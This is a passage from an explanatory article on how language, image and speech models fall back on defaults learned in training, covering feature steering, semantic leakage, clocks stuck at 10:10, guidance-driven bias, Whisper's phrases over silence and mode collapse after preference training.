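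One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also released a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Holding a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. When the researchers held a feature for addition high, Sonnet said that a short program that multiplied 1 by 2 gave 3, and explained that the program returned a sum.

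These experiments show that a single feature can cause an intrusion. The method does not depend on dictionaries, since Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering behaviour with neurons in open models works about as well as trained methods do. Other researchers have steered models with directions for character traits, known as persona vectors.

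Golden Gate Claude shows the effect of artificially amplifying a feature, not of skewed training data. *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety*, a podcast introduction from Cognitive Revolution, describes the Golden Gate Bridge feature as set to "an artificially high level". The setting was ten times the highest value the feature reached on the text the researchers examined. It also stayed on regardless of the question, whereas a feature normally switches on and off with the input. If a million more pages about the bridge entered the training data, Sonnet might develop more features for it, or come to expect it in more contexts. Nothing in the demonstration suggests that one of those features would then stay active during a conversation about cake.

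The Golden Gate Bridge feature is less specific than its label suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that weaker activations often came from other San Francisco landmarks, though they say the strongest activations affect behaviour most.

To connect an unprompted concept to a skew in the training data, researchers would have to work backward from the output. They would find the features active just before the concept appears, then switch them off to see whether it goes away. Templeton and colleagues did this for an ordinary inference. They gave Sonnet the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and switched off each active feature in turn. The two features that contributed most to "sad" over "happy" represented wanting to be alone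 and sadness. This shows that features also drive output at their natural strength, but here the prompt called for sadness.

### Semantic leakage

In ordinary use, a word in the prompt can bring in a concept that the task does not call for. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* In their tests, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". When the prompt described a man who liked koalas, the model gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. When asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes.

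To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 109 test prompts and paired each with a control that left out the suspect concept. For example, the control "His favorite food is" omits the test prompt's mention of koalas. They used three automatic measures of similarity in meaning to compare both answers with the concept. A pair scores 1 if the test answer is closer to the concept, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and it should be 50% if the concept has no influence.

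All 13 GPT and Llama models had rates well above 50%, from 61.2% to 85.5% depending on the model and the measure. If half the answers leaked and the rest were equally likely to fall on either side, the rate would be 50% + 25% = 75%, so the rate is not the share of answers that leak. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the study also compared answers from two of the models. For the larger Llama 3 chat model, their average rate was 66.7%, below the automatic range of 71.2–77.3% but still well above chance.

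Llama models leaked most when they always chose the likeliest next token, so leakage is part of their default behavior rather than an accident of random sampling. Leakage also crosses languages. Annotators' judgements gave GPT-4o Leak-Rates between 70.6% and 78.4% on prompts in Chinese, in Hebrew, and on prompts that began in either language and continued in English. A Chinese word must influence an English answer through its meaning, which is consistent with the multilingual features in Sonnet, though Gonen and colleagues did not look inside the models.

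Post-training seems to increase leakage. By one measure, the smaller Llama 3 model's leakage rate rose from 69.6% before instruction tuning to 78.1% after it. The rate was higher after tuning in all five pairs of Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning may reward leaking answers because they are less generic and seem to offer more information, but they have not tested this.

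Whether leakage counts as a distortion of the training data is harder to decide. Gonen and colleagues define it as a stronger connection than one would expect in "natural distributions", but their test compares two prompts without measuring such a distribution. Writers seldom mention that a character likes koalas and then drop the subject, so some leakage may reproduce the way stories are written. Counting how people continue the same sentences would help show how much.

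In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested whether smaller models, which have less capacity for associations, leak less. She ran four Qwen2.5 chat models on the original prompts and 720 new ones about colours. The table gives their Leak-Rates by two of the similarity measures, BERTScore and SentenceBERT.

| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
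| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 69.3% | 77.5% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 79.4% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| 3 billion | 83.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The smallest model leaked least in three of the four columns, but the trend with model size is otherwise weak. Smilga attributes the 3-billion-parameter model's high scores mostly to repetition. For example, when the prompt gave a cake tangerine orange icing, the model made the candles tangerine orange too. The rates for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models are close, and which is higher depends on the column.

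The smallest model's low leakage scores are not clearly a strength either, because a model can score low by giving the same default continuation regardless of the prompt. Smilga gave the models a sentence about a house painted in one of several colours, followed by "She saw a". The smallest model continued with a tree in the yard whatever the colour. The largest produced a ghostly figure for charcoal black and a squirrel on the roof for chestnut brown.

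## Image, vision and speech models that fall back on what is usual

Image, vision and speech models also fall back on defaults when the input should determine the output. Their errors are often easier to measure than those of language models because the correct output is clear. For example, a clock face shows a definite time, and a silent recording contains no words to transcribe.

### Bayes' rule and the ten-past-ten clock

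Bayes' rule describes how a request and a default combine. For an image generator, the rule is

P(image | request) ∝ P(request | image) × P(image)

P(image) is the prior, or how common that kind of image is in the training data. P(request | image) is the likelihood, or how often that kind of image comes with the words in the request. If the likelihood is about the same for every candidate image, the prior decides the output. This happens when the request is vague or the model has not learned how its words relate to what an image shows. The prior can also outweigh a clear request if the thing requested is rare enough.

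Clocks are a good example because watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. Suppose a model trains on a million pictures of clocks, of which 950,000 show 10:10, 1,000 show 2:35 and 49,000 show other times. Captions seldom give the time on the dial, so suppose "2:35" appears in 1 in 100 captions of clocks that show it and, for unrelated reasons, in 1 in 10,000 captions of the other clocks. Of the about 110 captions that contain "2:35", 95 belong to clocks showing 10:10, 10 to clocks showing 2:35 and 5 to the rest.

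When asked for a clock at 2:35, a model that learned these data perfectly would show 10:10 in 86% of its pictures and the right time in only 9%. It would reproduce the skew in its data without amplifying it. If half the existing pictures of clocks at 2:35 had captions giving the time, with no new pictures added, about 600 captions would give 2:35 and 500 of them would be correct. The model would then show the right time in 83% of its pictures.

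In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 image generators in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most recent models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, with the following results.

| What the prompt contained | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
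| --- | --- | --- |
| No time | not applicable | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

The last row covers 18 models because two could not accept a drawing. The small difference between digits and words could be due to chance.

A strong default does not always prevent a model from following the request. With no time given, Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10, but it got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 put only 6 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when no time was given, yet got none of the nine pictures with a requested time right. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time, while other models, including Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5, drew 10:10 on every clock whatever time the prompt requested. In six pictures from a pilot test,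 the requested time appeared as text on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

Cazzaniga did not examine any training data, and calls the link to advertising photographs plausible but untested. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. Four older generators placed both clock hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. The researchers trained one of them further on clocks covering the whole 12-hour cycle and supplied the angles of the hands as numbers, which raised accuracy to between 63% and 78%. Because they changed the data and the form of the request together, the result does not show which mattered more. Standard models also had trouble with fractions of round objects, often drawing the whole object or a conventional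 slice instead of the fraction requested.

### Why guidance favours typical images

Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt on purpose. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a widely used way of doing this. A diffusion model makes a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in it and removing some. During training, Ho and Salimans leave out the caption for a random share of the pictures, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a caption. During generation, they combine the two estimates:

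ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the caption and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 the model uses only the estimate made with the caption. A higher w pushes the picture further in whatever direction the caption changes the estimate. The result is approximately a sample from

p̃(z | c) ∝ p(z | c) × p(c | z)^w

By Bayes' rule, p(c | z) is proportional to p(z | c) / p(z), so it is high for pictures that are much more common with this caption than without it. Guidance therefore favours pictures that are easy to match to the caption.

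Suppose men appear in half of the pictures of people a model has learned from, and in 70% of those captioned "lawyer". Without guidance, the odds that the model draws a man for "lawyer" are 7 to 3. Guidance of strength w raises those odds to the power 1 + w, so the share of men becomes 84% at w = 1 and 97% at w = 3. This calculation treats all pictures of men as alike, and all pictures of women as alike. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that guidance makes images sharper and closer to the prompt, but makes less common kinds of image even rarer. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that early in a picture's formation, guidance speeds up the move toward the average of the pictures that fit the caption. Near the end, it draws similar pictures closer together, which removes fine variation.

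Guidance favours whatever distinguishes the caption's pictures from other pictures, which need not be the majority. Suppose 60% of the people in pictures generated without a caption are women, and lawyers are evenly split between men and women. The formula then makes 77% of lawyers men at w = 3. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found this pattern in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Stronger guidance tended to reduce the share of women in an occupation unless women already made up more than about 61% to 63% of the pictures. They attribute this to an excess of women in what the models generate without a prompt. When they shifted the empty prompt toward men, the threshold moved to about 50%.

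The formula also implies that guidance should help with an unusual request if the model has learned what the words mean. In the clock example, a clock at 2:35 is 100 times as likely as any other to have "2:35" in its caption, so guidance at w = 1 would raise the share of correct clocks from 9% to 91%. If a real generator uses guidance and still draws 10:10, it has probably learned very little connection between the time in the prompt and the position of the hands. Cazzaniga suggests a similar explanation for the clocks with the right time printed on the dial.

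### Amplification with the prompt held fixed

Early studies of image generators compared their output with real-world statistics. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports near-total amplification of some stereotypes relative to those statistics. Some stereotypes persisted even when the prompt contradicted them. For example, adding the word "wealthy" did not remove images of poverty.

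Seshadri and colleagues compared the model's output with its training data and found that most of the apparent amplification of gender bias disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts. The remaining amplification depended on the prompt's wording. It was a statistically significant 8.72 percentage points for "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation, but 1.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation. The captions and prompts also differed in ways other than gender words. For example, training captions with the word "president" included heads of companies and associations, whereas the model generated national leaders when prompted with that word.

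Their objection does not apply to an experiment that keeps the prompt and the trained model fixed and changes only the guidance. Kim and colleagues did this for 33 occupations. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across five guidance settings. *How I Met Your Bias* reports similar experiments on small models whose training data had a known skew, such as a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated images were less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and more skewed with strong guidance.

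Increasing the number of sampling steps also raised the share of Stable Diffusion's images of lawyers that matched the gender stereotype, from 94.9% to 98.7%. But most of the skew in these images was already in what the model had learned.

### What happens when the share of unsafe images changes

The most direct way to measure the effect of a skew is to train the same model on different mixtures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose* with images that a classifier had marked as unsafe, such as those showing violence or nudity. They trained versions of an image generator on about 8 million images each, varying the unsafe share from 0% to 9.6%. They tested each version on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images.

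| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Training on a larger number of unsafe images led to more unsafe output, but only when the prompts called for it. With ordinary prompts, the rate of unsafe output stayed around 1%, which is about the classifier's error level. In terms of Bayes' rule, a moderate change in the prior made no visible difference where the request made unsafe images very unlikely.

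Friedrich and colleagues call the increase from 1.2% unsafe images in the training data to 20.6% in the output a 17-fold amplification. This ratio compares responses to mostly adversarial prompts with the whole training set, a mismatch of the kind Seshadri and colleagues warn about. Comparing the rows with each other is more informative, and shows that adding 1.2% unsafe images raised unsafe output by about 4 percentage points, with the effect levelling off at higher shares.

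The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a set of 7.94 million images and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. But the most common kinds of unsafe image did not have the largest effect. In the mixture with 1.2% unsafe images, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images and accounted for 0.8 percentage points of the increase in unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

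Researchers removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, but the model trained on the remaining images still produced unsafe images for 13.6% of the test prompts. They suggest that the model can combine individually safe elements into an unsafe image.

### Invented objects and miscounted legs

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that are not there, an error called object hallucination. One explanation is co-occurrence in the training data. If forks usually appear with dining tables there, a model describing a table is more likely to mention a fork, even when the picture has none. The evidence for this is suggestive. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) examined 80 kinds of object in a standard image collection. The 30 most frequent kinds made up about 70% of the objects that models invented. The 20 kinds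 that appear most often with dining tables made up about 80% of the objects invented alongside them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found higher co-occurrence scores in descriptions with invented objects than in those without.

But frequent objects would also make up much of any accurate set of descriptions, so the 70% needs to be compared with their share of correctly named objects. Co-occurrence also leaves many cases unexplained. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) reports two sets of results, in which only 20% and 16% of invented objects were the most frequent companion of something the model had already mentioned. A weaker association may account for some of the rest.

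Counting allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change only one detail of a familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models of the time pictures of altered objects, such as three-legged birds and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, their average counting accuracy was 17.05% (1.01% for birds with an extra leg), and 75.70% of their answers matched the object's usual form. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings help to trigger the usual answer.

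Models still made this error in 2026. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures, so most of these errors were not random miscounts. Average accuracy was higher than in the earlier test, but this doesn't show progress, because the two tests used different pictures and most of the counts in *CounterCount* were small.

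The altered pictures were clear enough for people, so Bayes' rule explains the failure only if the models extract less evidence from a picture than it contains. Alzahrani and colleagues found signs that they do. The models' internal activity partly encoded the correct count, but their attention to the relevant parts was weaker when they gave the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the object in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the default. The models had more trouble with missing parts than with added ones, and gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the researchers had removed something, such as one of four legs.

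Relying on the prior is often sensible. In an ordinary photograph, what looks like a fifth leg on a dog is more likely to be a shadow or another dog's leg. The test pictures were made to be exceptions, but warning the models that some images had been altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points. The researchers otherwise switched reasoning off, including for the two commercial models, so the main results may understate what those models can do.

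### The phrases Whisper writes over silence

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, writes a transcript one token at a time. Silent audio contains no evidence for one sentence over another, so any text Whisper writes must come from its prior. The correct transcript of silence is empty, so errors are easy to count.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), researchers ran Whisper on recordings without speech. The text it invented was highly repetitive. "Thank you" accounted for 24.76% of the phrases and "thanks for watching" for 10.32%. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit to a subtitling platform. The researchers conclude that training on transcripts of videos is a strong factor.

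They infer this from the phrases, without finding them in the training data, but some are strong evidence. "Thank you" is common in all kinds of English and could have come from anywhere. The Amara credit made up only 0.46% of the invented phrases, but a separate model of general English gave it an extremely low probability, and it is hard to see where it would be common except in subtitles. The same thing happens in German. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) describes a conversation whose transcript ended with "Untertitel von" ("subtitles by") and a name. Credits and thanks tend to come at the end of a video, when people have often stopped talking, so Whisper may even have learned from its training data to associate them with silence.

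Speech recognition models also add invented text to transcripts. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues in which about 1% of transcripts contained content that nobody had said, and about 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Invented content was more common in recordings with long pauses, as one would expect if the model relies on what is usual in its training data when the sound gives little information.

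According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the large-v3 version of Whisper still writes text for 61.9% of silent recordings. Training it further on recordings without speech reduces this false text, but can also make it miss phrases like "thank you" when someone really says them. Of the versions the researchers trained this way, the one that produced the least false text transcribed only 29.2% of such spoken phrases.

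One solution was to collect 40,891 stock phrases in 100 languages and train Whisper on synthetic recordings of them and on recordings without speech, so that it could learn to write "thank you" only when the sound supported it. The rate at which Whisper wrote text over silence fell to 2.4%, and its recovery of spoken phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. However, the improved version still writes words over 47.8% of real noise recordings that contain no voice.

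### Intrusions that come from the prompt

Some unrequested details in images look like defaults but come from the meaning of words the user wanted only as lettering. For example, if a user asks for a café with a sign reading "Gone fishing", the model may add a fishing rod by the door. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this rendered-text semantic leakage in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*. They studied it in two commercial and four open image generators by masking the lettering in each picture and checking whether its meaning appeared in the rest.

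Li and colleagues trace the problem to the way users write their requests. A prompt contains both a description of the scene and the words for the sign, and a model can treat both as instructions. The model must have learned from its data that fishing involves rods, but rods need not be overrepresented there. Changing the prompt is a simple way to tell the two kinds of intrusion apart. If the sign reads "Happy birthday" instead, the fishing rod should disappear, perhaps replaced by a cake, but a clock in the same café will probably show 10:10 in both pictures. More varied training pictures might correct the clock, but removing the rod requires a model that keeps the words on a sign separate from the description of the scene.

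## How preference training narrows output to a few defaults

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator that was common before diffusion models. Developers train two networks together: a generator that turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator that classifies pictures as real or generated. The generator scores well when the discriminator classifies its pictures as real. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as all the 7s in a collection of handwritten digits. A generator with mode collapse might draw convincing 1s, 7s and 9s but never a 4, even if the collection has 6,000 pictures of each digit.

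This can happen because the discriminator usually scores each picture on its own, so a convincing seven scores well even if the generator never draws a four. The discriminator may later learn to reject sevens because they are usually fake, but the generator can then switch to another digit instead of drawing all ten. The training data in this example aren't skewed, so collapse onto a few defaults doesn't prove that those defaults were too common in the training data.

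Pretraining a language model discourages this kind of collapse, because the loss becomes very large if the model ignores a kind of text that keeps occurring. Most of the narrowing comes later. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight attributes of each story, including its genre, location and main character's name, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models wrote less varied stories.

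### Tests of random choice

There is no agreed distribution of stories for a model to write, but when a model chooses at random among equal options, each should come up equally often. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 tasks that tell a model to choose at random, half of them in text and half with pictures. They ran each task 50 times on seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases, an option that should have come up 25% of the time came up 97% of the time.

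Their randomness index divides the entropy of the choices by its highest possible value:

RI = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

where pₖ is the share of runs in which the model chose option k, and K is the number of options. The index is 1 if all options come up equally often and 0 if the model always makes the same choice. A model that picks one of four options 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time scores 0.12. On the English text tasks, average scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 when the tasks were in Chinese, so a model that seems fairly random in one language may not be in another.

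Zheng and colleagues switched reasoning off and allowed only the chosen label as an answer, so their results don't show how the models would do if they could reason first. They also tested only post-trained models, so the scores show a collapse but not what caused it. On the cause, Springer and colleagues cite earlier work by West and Potts, who found that post-trained models can be less random than their base models.

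### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Preference training with a reward model usually includes a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what this combination leads to. For a given prompt, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution and positive otherwise. The best possible distribution is

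π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into J. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, so a model asked for a joke would tell everyone the same one. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

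With the penalty, the model can keep some variety. The odds between any two answers a and b are

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

At β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's has its odds against that answer multiplied by 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum.

### Typicality bias

Small leads in reward would do less to create defaults if they were random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they consistently favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to process. If raters share this tendency, the reward includes a bonus for typical answers:

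r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real quality, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-probability as the measure of typicality, because a base model learns what ordinary text looks like. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the bonus into a power of the reference probability:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

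Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely under π_ref.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

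With α = 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the reference model is twice as likely to produce one joke as another equally good one, the trained model is 2^6.7, or about 100, times as likely to produce it. Suppose the reference model produces 99 equally good jokes, one of them 2% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. After training, the model produces the more common joke 51% of the time, even though a check of the data would find no overwhelmingly common joke.

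These numbers depend on β and the scale of the reward as well as the raters' bias. If β is 1 instead of 0.1, the two-to-one preference becomes only 3 to 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to which answer in a pair had the higher rating, so α is in log-odds, and the calculation assumes that the reward used in training is too.

A further problem is that α was fitted to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the matching α is 0.0057. At β = 0.1, γ is then 1.057, which raises a two-to-one preference only to 2.08 to 1. The hundredfold example applies only to one-token answers, such as a random number, and even then α was estimated from longer answers.

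A per-token bonus can still create a default. If one style of answer has an average log-likelihood 0.5 higher per token than another equally good style, its reward is 0.285 higher, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 17. This favors the more predictable style, which does not necessarily have the most common subject matter.

It is also unclear whether α measures a preference for familiar text. Of two equally correct answers, one may be better organised or easier to follow, and a base model will often give the clumsier one a lower likelihood. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, which gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. They didn't match these answers on correctness, so this evidence is weaker. GPT-4 supplied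 the ratings in one of the datasets, which suggests that a model acting as a judge can have a similar preference.

The researchers also measured diversity at successive training stages of Tulu 3, a family of open models. On a poem-writing task, the diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training nearly halved the remaining diversity, as expected from typicality bias. But most of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preferences.

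### Collapse without biased raters

Training can narrow a model's output even when raters don't prefer familiar answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training objective. The optimum contains exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, so a small difference in reward becomes a large ratio of probabilities. At β = 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other answer by about 22,000. Almost all the probability then goes to a single answer, even though the algorithm has optimized its objective correctly.

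If two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds where they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β, the weight on the penalty for departing from that model. Ties are common when a fixed rule marks answers right or wrong. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the optimally trained model will be too. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore pass on a skew from the pretraining data without adding to it or correcting it.

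The two explanations are compatible. The objective explains why small differences in reward matter so much, and typicality bias is one reason why those differences might repeatedly favour the same kind of answer. But they predict different defaults. Typicality bias favours text that was already likely under the base model, while the objective alone can promote anything with a slightly higher score, including a verbal habit that was rare in the pretraining data. Typicality bias is therefore a poor explanation for a default that was unlikely in the base model but became much more common after preference training.

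*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training that maximises average reward. In that analysis, a KL penalty only pushes against the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) recommends using a different measure of distance from the reference model to preserve variety, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that both the usual form of KL and its reverse can lead to collapse when developers leave the rewards unchanged.

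### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of post-training, so researchers can see how much each stage contributes to the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that descend from one base model. Think models reason before answering and were fine-tuned on data from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly and were fine-tuned on data from a broader set of sources. For RL-Zero models, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

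The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between those lists. They removed the Think models' reasoning first, so the scores cover only final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
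| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of diversity in both model lines that used it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' 62% loss to the narrow range of answers from two teachers. If the fine-tuning examples are alike, a model that gives similar answers is reproducing its data accurately. Its output-to-data ratio would be high when measured against the pretraining corpus, but might be close to 1 when measured against the fine-tuning data.

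Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, so the broader data raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. This supports the idea that the data matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions.

Preference training had little effect on the Think models, perhaps because they had little variety left. In the Instruct models, it removed 23 of the remaining 62 points of variety, more than a third. Human raters' taste for familiar text can't fully explain this loss, because the Instruct preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model.

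The 93% for RL-Zero may not mean that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety, because these models also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A model acting as judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's. None of their rewards was for creative writing, so little in their training pushed their stories toward a default.

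Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so in theory its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but the RL-Zero models were far from that optimum. Training probably stopped long before reaching it, and a pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't favour any one of them. The loss of variety still depended on the type of reward. RL-Zero models trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those trained on code kept 88%.

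Some loss of variety is an improvement, since a base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. To find out how much of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the narrowing that remained was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. By this measure, removing wrong answers explains most of the narrowing on code but less than half of it on mathematics and formatting.

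On PRISM, which tests whether models give a single perspective on contested topics, the Think models lost 78% of the base model's variety. The questions have no agreed right answers, so the researchers could not separate out wrong ones. The figure is based on how similar the answers are in overall meaning, so it does not show that 78% of opinions disappeared. The Think models still contradicted themselves from one answer to the next, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency. In the Instruct models, both variety and contradictions decreased, which suggests that their positions had also converged.

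Readers may miss the narrowing because the answers' wording can become more varied as their content converges. On a story-writing task, the Think models' score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. As with the lighthouse-keeper stories, a reader would have to read many of them to notice the loss of variety in meaning.

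The narrowing also remained when the researchers made Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell sharply on several tasks, but variety hardly changed, because the defaults are part of what the model learned and don't depend on it reasoning first.

### Fine-tuning can also leave output too varied

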